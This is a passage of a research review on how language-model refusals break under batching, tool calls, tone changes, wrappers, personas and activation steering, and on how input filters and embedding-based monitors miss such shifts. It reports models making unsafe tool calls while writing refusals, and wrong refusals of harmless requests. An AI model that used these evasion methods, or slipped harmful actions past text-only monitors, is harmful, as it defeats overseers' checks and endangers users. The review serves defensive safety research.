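Some businesses save money by putting several questions into one prompt, so the model processes the shared instructions only once. A visitor to the cinema's website might do the same for convenience and ask, "What time does the film start? Where can I park? How does the film end?" The request for the ending is unchanged, but it now follows two other questions.

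Kim and colleagues placed one harmful question, with no disguise or argument, among harmless ones, mostly school math problems. They counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three judge models classified it that way. They tested three models from 2025 and 2026: GPT-5.3 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. None of the 100 JailbreakBench requests got a harmful answer when sent alone. When the requests were sent in batches, the attack success rates were 52%, 66% and 53%, respectively.

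Length doesn't explain the result. On Llama 3.1 8B, the batches succeeded 55% of the time with an average of 906 tokens, while an attack that buries the request in a long text succeeded 40% of the time with 6,654. The topic of the other questions mattered more than length. When they were related to the harmful one, success fell from 55% to 31% on Llama and from 65% to 12% on Phi-4. All three models tested for the effect of position refused most often when the harmful question came last.

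The researchers then measured activity in the open models along the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that separates refused requests from answered ones. This activity fell as the batch grew. A signal of harm was still present at the harmful question, but it had faded by the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

Training on batches repaired most of the damage, but how much depended on the method. The researchers trained two models on 500 examples of five-question batches and tested them on batches of twelve. Plain fine-tuning on good answers lowered Llama's average attack success rate from 41.3% to 23.8%. Preference training, which also showed the model bad answers to avoid, lowered it to 0.5%. The models still answered harmless batches about as well as before. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models needed a stronger preference for the safe answer,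 not just exposure to the format.

Filters on the input did worse as the batches grew. Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, flagged 92% of the harmful questions when they came alone and 27% in batches of nine. Batching also lowered perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, from an average of 26.9 for the harmful questions alone to 6.9 for the nine-question batches. The math problems averaged 10.1. A filter that looks for high perplexity would therefore be less likely to flag a batch than a harmful question on its own.

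### Tool calls in place of chat

Many models can now call software functions that send an email or change a record. The cinema's assistant might refuse to type the ending in the chat but then email the visitor a plot summary that contains it.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in chat carry over to such actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half harmless. Each request came in a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. Fixed rules checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or leaving out a required authorization. The main measure is

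D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

D covers only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't get a high score simply by rarely refusing. The last two columns give D under two system prompts.

| Model | Refused in chat | D overall | D, neutral system prompt | D, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
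| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Added pressure raised D for Qwen3 and Mistral but not for the other three models, so most of the failures needed no jailbreak wording. Safety reminders helped every model, though Mistral only barely. Command R's low score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

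The tool versions differed from the chat versions in wording as well as in available tools, because they named specific functions and the chat versions could not. Part of the gap may therefore come from wording. Some of it may also be chance, since a model that refuses a request once can answer it on another try.

Still, other studies found the same gap. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) observed it in every frontier model they tested. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which used open models and plain harmful requests, 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. A monitor that checked only the text would have recorded these as successful refusals. The same study fine-tuned models on written refusals without any tool calls. In three combinations of model and training method, this reduced harmful calls without affecting harmless ones, but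 each combination was run only once.

Comparing refusals in chat and tool use requires a careful definition of refusal. A model without the right tool may reply that it can't carry out the request and then explain how to do it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such replies as non-refusals unless the model also objects to the harm. Counting them all as refusals would make chat look safer than it is and exaggerate the gap between chat and tool use.

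### Eleven tones

A visitor who writes "I've been so curious, how does the film end?" asks for the same thing as one who writes "Stop dodging and tell me how the film ends." In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful requests from three public datasets (MultiJail, JailbreakHub and HarmBench) in 11 tones, including polite, fearful and threatening. One set of rewrites used a fixed template for each tone, and GPT-4.1 wrote a more natural second set. Sixteen models answered, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was ethical.

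The largest rise was on Llama 3.2 3B, whose attack success rate on HarmBench went from 7.0% with neutral wording to 64.5% with natural rewrites. The average HarmBench rate across the 16 models was 10.4% with neutral wording, 19.8% with templates and 36.1% with natural rewrites.

The results for single tones look very different. The table gives averages over the same models on HarmBench. A failure is "new" if the model had handled the same request safely in neutral wording. The last column is the neutral average of 10.4% minus the failures that the tone shares with neutral wording.

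| Tone | Unsafe answers | New failures | Neutral failures that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 9.7 | 6.9 |
| Kind | 12.2% | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Sad | 9.8% | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Polite | 7.8% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Desperate | 4.7% | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| Angry | 4.4% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Threatening | 2.8% | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 1.6 | 9.3 |
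| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 1.2 | 9.3 |

The 36.1% can't be an average across these tones, because the highest rate for any one of them is 13.8%. The headline figures almost certainly count a request as failed if any of the 11 tones got an unsafe answer. The paper's formula counts responses, but its discussion refers to "at least one linguistic style" getting through. All the HarmBench rates are also multiples of 0.5%, which is expected when counting 200 requests but unlikely when counting 2,200 responses.

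The models therefore had one chance to fail with neutral wording and 11 across the tones. As with the past-tense rewrites, the single-attempt figures are the better guide to drift, and they are much milder. If all users adopted a curious tone, the average failure rate would rise by 3.4 points. Eight of the 11 tones made the models safer on average than neutral wording did.

However, a small change in the average failure rate can hide many changes in individual outcomes. With a curious tone, 9.0% of requests failed that had not failed in the original wording. Only 4.8% failed in both wordings, so more than half of the original failures disappeared. The outcome changed for about 15% of requests, while the failure rate moved by 3.4 points. Even the polite tone, which lowered the overall rate, broke refusals on 3.3% of requests. If the cinema's assistant keeps one film's ending secret when asked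 neutrally, that is only moderate evidence that it will do so when a visitor asks politely.

We can't tell how much of the turnover comes from tone, because any paraphrase might produce some of it. A good control would be 11 neutral paraphrases of each request, which would also show how much of the 36.1% comes from having 11 chances.

### Rewriting inputs in a neutral tone

Panda and Rai also tested a defense that leaves the model unchanged. GPT-4.1 rewrites each incoming message in neutral language, and the model receives only the rewritten version. This lowered the average attack success rate on HarmBench from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the 10.4% for the original neutral wording. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rate fell from 64.5% to 21.0%, still three times its rate for the original wording.

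The drop on JailbreakHub was too large for tone to explain. The average was 32.1% with the original wording, 48.7% with natural rewrites and 5.7% with neutral rewrites. The dataset draws on jailbreak prompts that people shared online, and a short neutral paraphrase may have removed their tricks along with their tone.

The experiment used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how neutral rewriting affects harmless ones. The rewriting adds a second model call to every message and can remove details that matter. If a visitor writes "I'm scared of flashing lights, is this film all right for me?", the fear is part of the question. The measurement is also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4.1 wrote the natural rewrites, neutralized them and judged the answers. In a check of 400 answers against human labels, it missed unethical answers in 6.0% of cases, often where the harm was in the rhetoric.

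### Putting the same wrappers around harmful and harmless requests

A developer could instead train the model on rewritten requests, but using this method to fix the past-tense weakness increased wrong refusals. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for this kind of side effect. If a certain form appears only in harmful requests during training, the model may learn to refuse any request in that form.

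*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers some support, though it changed the form of answers rather than requests. The model was trained on answers that explained why a request was a problem without using refusal phrases. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every such answer, the model wrongly refused harmless requests more often. The phrase had apparently become associated with refusing, even though it has no connection to safety.

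Wu and colleagues therefore put the same seven kinds of wrapper, such as an academic purpose, a fictional scene, a persona or a demand about format, around 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Given "I'm writing a thesis on cinema. Tell me how the film ends", the model learns to write out the plain request, "Tell me how the film ends", and then respond as it did to that request before this training. The wrapper no longer predicts whether the model should refuse, because harmful and harmless requests have the same kinds of wrapper.

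They developed two versions. WIFA-Boost trains on the wrapped data and then trains again with the harmless requests unwrapped. A-GCRT adds a direct penalty for treating the same request differently in different wrappers. For each wrapped prompt it computes a score s, the model's strongest preference for a first token that begins a refusal minus its strongest preference for one that begins an answer. A positive score means the model leans toward refusing. For three wrappings of one request with mean score s̄, the penalties are

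consistency = average of (sᵢ − s̄)²

direction = max(0, m − s̄) if the request is harmful, or max(0, m + s̄) if it is harmless

Suppose a harmful request gets scores of 6, 5 and 1 in three wrappers, and the margin m is 5. The mean is 4, so the consistency penalty is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, and the direction penalty is 1. Training lowers both by raising the score in the third wrapper, where the refusal was weakest. The consistency penalty alone would not be enough, since a model that answered everything would be perfectly consistent.

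The first column of results below shows the average refusal rate on five kinds of rewrite from *SORRY-Bench*: Caesar cipher, logical appeal, misrepresentation, slang and technical terms. The other two columns show wrong refusals on OR-Bench and XSTest, two sets of harmless requests that can look dangerous.

| Model and training | Refusal of rewritten requests | Wrong refusals, OR-Bench | Wrong refusals, XSTest |
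|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 22.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| with WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% | 20.9% |
| with A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 30.5% | 30.9% | 14.4% |
| with WIFA-Boost | 46.8% | 64.3% | 16.7% |
| with A-GCRT | 42.2% | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 25.2% | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| with WIFA-Boost | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.1% |
| with A-GCRT | 41.4% | 28.5% | 11.4% |

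Both versions made every model refuse more of the rewritten harmful requests. WIFA-Boost roughly doubled wrong refusals on OR-Bench. A-GCRT had a much smaller effect on wrong refusals, but no model improved on both sets of harmless requests. Qwen's wrong refusals fell on OR-Bench and rose on XSTest, and the reverse was true for the other two models.

The ablations, which removed parts of the method, don't clearly confirm the idea behind it. On Qwen, training on wrapped harmful requests alone produced 65.6% wrong refusals on OR-Bench. Adding plain harmless requests raised the rate to 72.7%, and wrapping more of the harmless requests raised it to 76.0%. Only the full A-GCRT penalty brought the rate below the original model's. But OR-Bench was not built around these wrappers, so it is a poor test of whether a wrapper has become a cue for refusal. Wrapped harmless requests that the model had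 not seen in training would test this directly.

The training carried over to other attacks. On 15 attack types absent from the training data, the average success rate across the three models fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and to 12.4% with A-GCRT.

A-GCRT helped much less with ordinary changes of wording than with the Caesar cipher, which accounted for about 70% of its gain on Qwen's rewritten requests. Refusals of requests in the cipher rose from 10.2% to 97.3%, but this may not have prevented much harm, because small models can seldom give useful answers in cipher. Mistral 7B's compliance fell to zero on the Caesar cipher in the original *SORRY-Bench* tests, so Qwen may have learned to refuse where it used to produce nonsense. Qwen's refusal rate rose only from 49.5% to 56.1% for slang, and fell from 50.5% to 49.8% for technical terms. WIFA-Boost did better on both, at 75.2% and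 69.5%, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests in OR-Bench.

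## Personas given to the model or the user

A persona is a short description of the model or the user that software or a person adds to a prompt. The cinema might start every prompt with "You are Max, a cheerful usher who loves talking about films", which gives the model a role. Or it might add "The visitor is a film student who has already seen this film", which describes the user. In both cases the visitor still types "Tell me how the film ends", so a persona, unlike a change of tone, can leave the visitor's own words unchanged.

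Giving the model a role and describing the user may affect refusal for different reasons. A role is an instruction about how to behave, and a model playing a chatty usher might well give away a film's ending. A description of the user can make the request harmless, for example if the user has already seen the film, although the model can't check whether the description is true.

Ordinary products commonly give the model a role or a description of the user. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) lists education, healthcare and the simulation of human respondents as uses for assigned roles. One example is a Socratic tutor that asks questions and holds back the answers. For personalization, many chat assistants store facts about users, or let them fill in a profile, and add this text to later prompts. Most of the evidence on refusal concerns roles, so much less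 is known about user descriptions.

### Hate speech written in character

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, wanted examples of hate speech to train filters, but safety-trained models usually refuse to write such examples. They collected descriptions of 2,285 speakers, some inferred from posts on the forum 4chan and others taken from a general collection. They asked eight models to write a short monologue for each speaker, as if for a novel. For three of the models, they compared refusals of these prompts with refusals of direct requests.

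| Model | Refused, direct request | Refused, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

The same method removed more than two-thirds of GPT-4o mini's refusals and about an eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's. The effect depends on the model, and none of these three is current.

The drop can't be attributed to the persona alone, because the prompt also told the model that it was a creative writer and that the text was fiction with an educational purpose. A fairer test would keep the novel and leave out the description of the speaker.

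The two columns may cover different kinds of request. Zhang and colleagues describe 3,400 prompts per condition, but all three persona figures match, to the decimal place, the share of prompts without a usable answer in their full run of 155,380 prompts per model. Half the prompts in that run asked for positive views of a group, which a model has less reason to refuse. If the figures come from the full run, they exaggerate the effect on harmful requests.

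Most of the answers that GPT-4o mini gave instead of refusing were not hate speech. A vote of six judges classed only 3.6% of its answers in the full run as hateful. Elsewhere the paper gives higher shares for the same model, 21.3% for speakers from 4chan and 6.8% for the others, and does not explain the difference.

### A role that raises refusals

Giving a model a role can make it refuse more often. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested a "safety monitor" role, which raised refusals on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%. A much shorter description of the same role raised them by 8.9 percentage points, about half as much. Similarly, the cinema's assistant may guard the ending better when it plays a strict usher who hates spoilers than when it has no role.

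The 53.2% matches the rate for Qwen2.5 7B with an empty system prompt. The paper's main comparison gives a slightly lower figure for the safety role and shows how much the result varies between models. The middle column averages all 12 personas in the study, most of them experts in subjects such as math or writing.

| Model | Default prompt | Average persona | Safety role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.7% | 53.2% | 69.6% |
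| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 17.7% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.4% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whether a persona increased refusals depended on its content. The average persona slightly lowered them on the first three models. The last two models had been trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues think this training erased their refusals, so a safety persona had none left to strengthen.

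Most of the rates are multiples of 1/79, which suggests that the test used only 79 prompts. The headline gain would then be 14 extra refusals, and Llama's gain would be eight. The study doesn't report how often the safety role led to wrong refusals. It did find that expert personas lowered the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, from 71.6% to 68.0% in their shortest form and 66.3% in their longest.

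To keep the benefits without these losses, Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a small add-on trained to imitate the model's answers under a persona. A switch turns it on only for requests where a persona is likely to help. PRISM raised Qwen's refusals on JailbreakBench from 55.7% to 62.0% and left MMLU unchanged, but it did not increase Llama's refusals. Prompts under this method contain no persona text, so a measure of input distance would have nothing to detect.

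### Personas and wrong refusals

Personas can also change how models treat harmless requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues gave 16 open models three classification tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and rating offensiveness. The prompts asked how a person with a given identity, such as a Muslim or a woman, would label a text. That person could be anyone, so the prompts neither gave the model a role nor described the user.

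The study used 15 such personas and nine versions of the prompt. It tested only a sample of the combinations, because testing all of them on every text would have taken too long. A fixed rule identified refusals by their stock opening phrases. On average, models refused 1.4% of the logic questions, 5.6% of the politeness ratings and 14.7% of the offensiveness ratings.

On the offensiveness task, wrong refusals fell from 87.4% for Llama 2 13B to 23.5% for Llama 3 8B and 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. They also fell from 17.3% for Qwen 1.5 32B to zero for Qwen 2.5 32B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable, and that earlier work may have overestimated their effect. In the Gemma family, however, wrong refusals rose from 0.2% for the first 7B model to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

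The results without a persona help explain the warning about overestimates. Llama 2 13B refused about 75% of requests to rate offensiveness even without a persona, and adding one raised that rate by only 12 percentage points. Someone who studied only that model could easily attribute refusals to personas when the task had caused them. But for Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B, nearly all the wrong refusals appeared only with a persona. In a statistical comparison of the whole experiment, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt.

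The refusal rate also depended on which persona the prompt named. Averaged over models and tasks, it was 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person.

Several models also refused far more often when they could answer freely than when they had to reply with only a label. Llama 3 8B, for instance, refused 54.6% of requests to rate offensiveness when it could answer freely. This is some evidence that a fixed answer format can reduce refusals, at least for harmless tasks.

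In another experiment, personas almost eliminated wrong refusals. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to divide points between members of two groups defined by something trivial, such as which painter they preferred. When the prompt named the psychology experiment the task comes from, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona. Adding one sentence that described the model as warm and cooperative reduced the refusal rate to 2.5%, and one that described it as skeptical and independent reduced the rate to 1.9%.

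Two opposite characters had nearly the same effect, so perhaps any role would have that effect. Bose points out that a bare name with no character traits would test this, but the experiment didn't include one, and it covered only one model. The finding also nearly went unnoticed, because the model wrote its refusals with curly apostrophes and the program, which searched for straight ones, initially classified them as badly formatted answers.

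### Personas that fade in long conversations

A persona's effect can change over a conversation even though its text stays in the prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers inserted the same test questions, some harmful and some harmless but alarmingly worded.

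At the start of a conversation, models with a persona were more likely than those without one to comply with harmful requests, and they also refused more harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more harmful requests, and their behavior, personality scores and vocabulary moved toward those of models without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona's description. In the interviews, however, refusals of harmless requests kept rising, so a return to no-persona behavior does not fully explain why the models became safer.

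The judge counted only explicit refusals, not answers that mocked or dodged the question in character, so the results may overstate the early compliance. In one example, a model playing a clueless office manager misunderstood a violent request and talked about exposing a politician's failings. The judge would not count this as a refusal, although the answer was useless to an attacker.

The conversations in which personas faded were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, so most users would meet the persona near its strongest. Testing the cinema's assistant, Max, after 100 rounds of small talk would probably make him look safer than he is for a visitor who asks about the ending straight away. A monitor that embeds each message separately gives "Tell me how the film ends" the same embedding in round 1 and round 100, even if the assistant's answer has changed.

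### Pushing a model's activations toward a persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for the connection between persona and refusal inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. These models process text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. Zhong and Li instructed the models to be compliant in some prompts and the opposite in others, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts. This difference, v, is the direction of a compliant persona.

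They then gave the models 313 harmful requests with an ordinary system prompt and changed the activations h at layer 20:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. In a second step they could remove whatever part of the activations pointed along the persona direction, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1:

h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂

For example, let h = (1, 4) and v = v̂ = (1, 0). A push with α = 3 gives (4, 4), and the removal then gives (0, 4). The removal takes out both the added 3 and the original 1.

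The results for Llama were as follows. "Degenerate" answers were incoherent or leaked only part of the harmful content.

| Change to the activations | Refused | Complied | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
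| Same, persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

Pushing the models along the persona direction nearly eliminated Llama's refusals. It affected Qwen less, cutting refusals from 69.0% to 31.9%. The persona direction overlapped only slightly with the refusal direction, so the push was not just a reversed refusal signal.

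Zhong and Li conclude that the model still detects the harm and that the persona stops it from expressing the refusal in its late layers. The restoration to 96.8% is weaker support for this than it seems, because the researchers removed the persona direction at the same layer, immediately after adding it, which mostly cancels the addition. Removing it at layer 18 could hardly have worked, since that came before the addition. The result at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers had by then processed the altered activations. Removing the persona direction there still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction restored none.

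A persona in the prompt is present from the first layer and could interfere with the detection of harm. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the push at layer 20 comes too late.

The experiment altered activations, not prompts, so it doesn't show that telling a model "You are Max" has the same effect. A connection is plausible because the direction came from prompts, but those prompts explicitly asked the model to comply. The change to the activations may also have been larger than any prompt could produce, since more than half of Llama's answers became degenerate. A more direct test would be to give the model ordinary persona prompts, measure how far they move its activations along this direction, and check whether removing that movement restores refusals. The researchers also extracted a direction for the user's persona but did not use it in the refusal tests.

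The experiment shows that refusal can collapse even when the input is identical. Every input-distance measure would therefore give zero between the runs with and without the push.

### The same persona in every prompt

Suppose that from Monday the cinema begins every prompt with the same description of Max. A monitor that embeds only the visitors' messages will miss this, as it would a change to the chat template, even if Max gives away endings all week.

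If the monitor embeds the whole prompt, the prefix can move every embedding. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it adds (0, 4, 3) to each of the made-up embeddings used earlier.

| Request | Without Max | With Max |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how the film ends" | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 5, 5) |
| "How did the film end?" | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 6, 4) |
| A question about parking | (1, 2, −2) | (1, 6, 1) |

Each request has moved by √(0² + 4² + 3²) = 5, and so has the batch average. That is more than the straight-line distance of about 4.2 between the first request and the parking question. The monitor raises an alarm, but the alarm contains no information about refusal. If the description of a strict usher added (4, 0, 3) instead, the average would also move by 5, so the monitor would report the same number even if one usher revealed every ending and the other revealed none.

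After a few days of alarms, the operator will probably build a new reference set from prompts that include Max. Now the same shift c is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out:

(x + c) − (y + c) = x − y

The distance between batch averages goes back to what it would have been without Max. So do Mahalanobis distance and MMD with a Gaussian kernel, because both depend only on differences between embeddings. The alarm stops, whether or not the assistant is keeping the ending secret again.

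In cosine distance, the shared text makes all the prompts look more alike instead of canceling out. In the example, it reduces the distance between the two questions about the ending from 0.11 to 0.02, and between the first of them and the parking question from 1 to 0.18. This would make a change in what visitors ask harder to notice.

Real embedding models don't add exactly the same numbers to every text, so some trace of the persona may remain after the reference set changes. They can also fail more completely than in the example. By default, the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces. If Max's description takes up all of them, every prompt gets the same embedding, whatever the visitor typed.

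For a fixed role, the operator can compare the current persona text, character by character, with the text used in the safety assessment, which is simpler than measuring any distance. If the text has changed, the old refusal rate may no longer apply. User descriptions are harder to handle because they differ from person to person and change as the software gathers more information. They may also be far apart in an embedding. In a random sample of 2,285 of the speaker descriptions collected by Zhang and colleagues, the average cosine distance from one description to its nearest neighbor was 0.31. If user profiles vary as much, a monitor that embeds them together with the messages could easily miss a change of tense in the request at the end.

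## Detectors that flag unusual prompts

A monitor can combine several measures of how unusual a prompt is instead of relying on a single distance from the average text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of this kind, called T3, which learns only from safe prompts and flags any prompt far from them.

They argue that a filter trained on known attacks will always lag behind attackers, who only need to find a form the filter hasn't seen. They also think that ordinary requests fill a fairly small region of embedding space, and that adversarial prompts have to leave it to exploit a model's weaknesses. If so, an operator needs a good sample of normal use but no examples of attacks. The sample can be small, since T3's AUROC approached 0.9 with about 1,000 safe prompts.

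### How T3 scores a prompt

In a test on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, straight-line distance from the average safe text separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the safe texts vary in each direction, reached 0.944. The toxic texts apparently differed most in directions where safe texts vary little.

Nearly all of the 10,000 safe texts lay at a distance of about 32 from their average, rather than close to it. This is the distance to expect if the 1,024 numbers in an embedding vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, because their squared deviations then add up to about 1,024, and √1024 = 32. A text at distance 10 would therefore be very odd, but a monitor that flags only large distances would miss it.

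T3 instead uses a prompt's neighbors. It embeds the prompt with three models and computes four numbers from each embedding. Two of these numbers use neighborhoods around the safe reference prompts, each extending to that prompt's k-th nearest reference prompt. "Precision" is 1 if the new prompt falls inside at least one neighborhood and 0 otherwise. "Density" depends on how many neighborhoods it falls inside.

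The other two numbers use a neighborhood around the new prompt that extends to its k-th nearest neighbor among the other prompts under test. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside this neighborhood, and "coverage" is 1 if it contains any reference prompt. Suppose the cinema's reference set consists of ordinary questions about films and parking. A message in cipher would probably fall outside every reference prompt's neighborhood, while "How did the film end?" would be close to other questions about films.

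This gives 12 numbers per prompt. A density model turns them into one score by estimating how common that combination is among safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues tried two versions, a mixture of bell curves fitted to the safe data and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of that data.

The table gives the AUROC of both versions and of plain Mahalanobis distance. OffensEval consists of tweets, and the other sets consist of prompts.

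| Test set | Mahalanobis distance | T3, mixture | T3, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.726 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.968 | 0.958 |
| HarmBench | 0.415 | 0.758 | 0.810 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.759 | 0.862 |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0.679 | 0.580 |

The one-class SVM version scored at least 0.963 on all six toxicity sets. It scored 0.862 on JailbreakBench, the best of any detector tested there and slightly ahead of OpenAI's moderation service at 0.837. But on XSTest it did barely better than guessing, and its OffensEval score fell to about 0.9 in runs with larger embedding models.

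Mahalanobis distance did much worse in these tests than in the first comparison. The safe texts in that comparison seem to have come from a single collection, while these tests mixed several. A more varied reference set makes it harder for any prompt to stand out.

The paper also reports an error rate, which it defines as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The numbers instead fit the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe ones pass. For example, in a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, 17 of the 18 rates are multiples of 1/600, and several of those can't be multiples of 1/1,500. On this reading, the one-class SVM version missed 2% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval, 45% of the JailbreakBench prompts and 88% of the XSTest prompts.

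### Harmful requests that look ordinary

XSTest has 450 short prompts. Of these, 250 are harmless but look dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and 200 are harmful requests with similar wording. Changing one word can change what a prompt asks for, as in "Tell me when the film ends" and "Tell me how the film ends".

T3 probably faced an easier task than telling such pairs apart, because Ganguly and colleagues took the safe prompts for this comparison from their own collection of ordinary instructions, not from XSTest. They don't say which XSTest prompts they counted as harmful. The error rates are all multiples of 1/210, so they apparently used 210 prompts, which matches neither the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest nor the full set. Whichever prompts they used, T3 could hardly distinguish them from everyday instructions.

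Plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing. Its AUROC of 0.229 means that in about 77% of pairs, the XSTest prompt was closer to the average safe text than the safe prompt was. One likely reason is that XSTest prompts are short, grammatical English sentences, while real instructions may include code or long documents.

This is evidence against using distance to find harmful requests, but it doesn't quite refute the claim that adversarial prompts must be unusual. That claim is about prompts that get past refusals, and XSTest's harmful prompts are plain requests that a model may refuse without a detector. Past-tense questions are a better counterexample, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion got past GPT-4o's refusals with single questions in normal English.

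The mathematics behind T3 doesn't establish the claim either. It shows that the neighbor statistics differ on average when safe and harmful prompts have different distributions. With very many prompts, the average coverage of harmful prompts approaches

average of 1 − exp(−λkr)

Here λ is the number of reference prompts divided by the number of test prompts, k is the number of neighbors, and r is the density of safe prompts around a given prompt divided by the density of harmful ones. Suppose λk = 1, and half of the harmful prompts have r = 0.5 and half have r = 1.5. Coverage is 0.39 for the first half and 0.78 for the second, or about 0.59 on average. It would be 0.63 if safe and harmful prompts had identical distributions. A large batch would be enough to detect this difference, but half of the harmful prompts look more typical than safe prompts do.

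The best evidence on the other side comes from HILL, an attack that turns harmful commands into questions from someone who seems to be studying the subject. Although these prompts read like ordinary questions, T3 separated 46 of them from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.98 and missed only two at the threshold used for the error rates.

However, the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions, so the test can't show whether T3 detected the harm or the learner's style. If T3 flags "I'm studying film, could you explain how this story ends?", it may also flag "I'm studying film, could you explain how a projector works?"

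### Whether the detector recognizes the source of a text

The same problem affects T3's best results. In the toxicity tests, the safe texts were instructions written for AI assistants, while several of the toxic sets came from Twitter. A detector that only separated tweets from instructions, regardless of toxicity, might score almost perfectly. Researchers could check this by measuring how often T3 flags the harmless tweets in the same Twitter datasets.

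Language may have a similar effect. T3 scored between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues describe its safe training text as English. If the safe test prompts were in English too, a detector could flag a toxic Japanese prompt simply because it was Japanese.

In another test, on WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled "harmful" or written in an adversarial style. When T3 flagged a harmless request written in that style, they therefore counted the false alarm as a correct detection.

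Two tests took both kinds of text from the same source, with very different results. One used HH-RLHF, a dataset of answer pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. No method, including T3, did much better than chance at separating the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The two answers in a pair often differed by only a few words, and their cosine similarity was above 0.95. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because even the preferred answers contained a lot of profanity. A rejected answer also isn't always harmful. But their appendix lists the same dataset among the sources of T3's safe prompts for the main tests, so the reference set may not have been entirely safe.

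The other test used OR-Bench, which has toxic prompts as well as harmless ones that can look dangerous. After learning from 3,500 of the harmless prompts, T3 separated 1,500 others from 600 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. This is the strongest evidence that T3 detects more than the source of a text, and it suggests that operators should include borderline harmless requests in the reference set. T3 still missed at least 22% of the toxic prompts when it let 95% of the harmless ones through.

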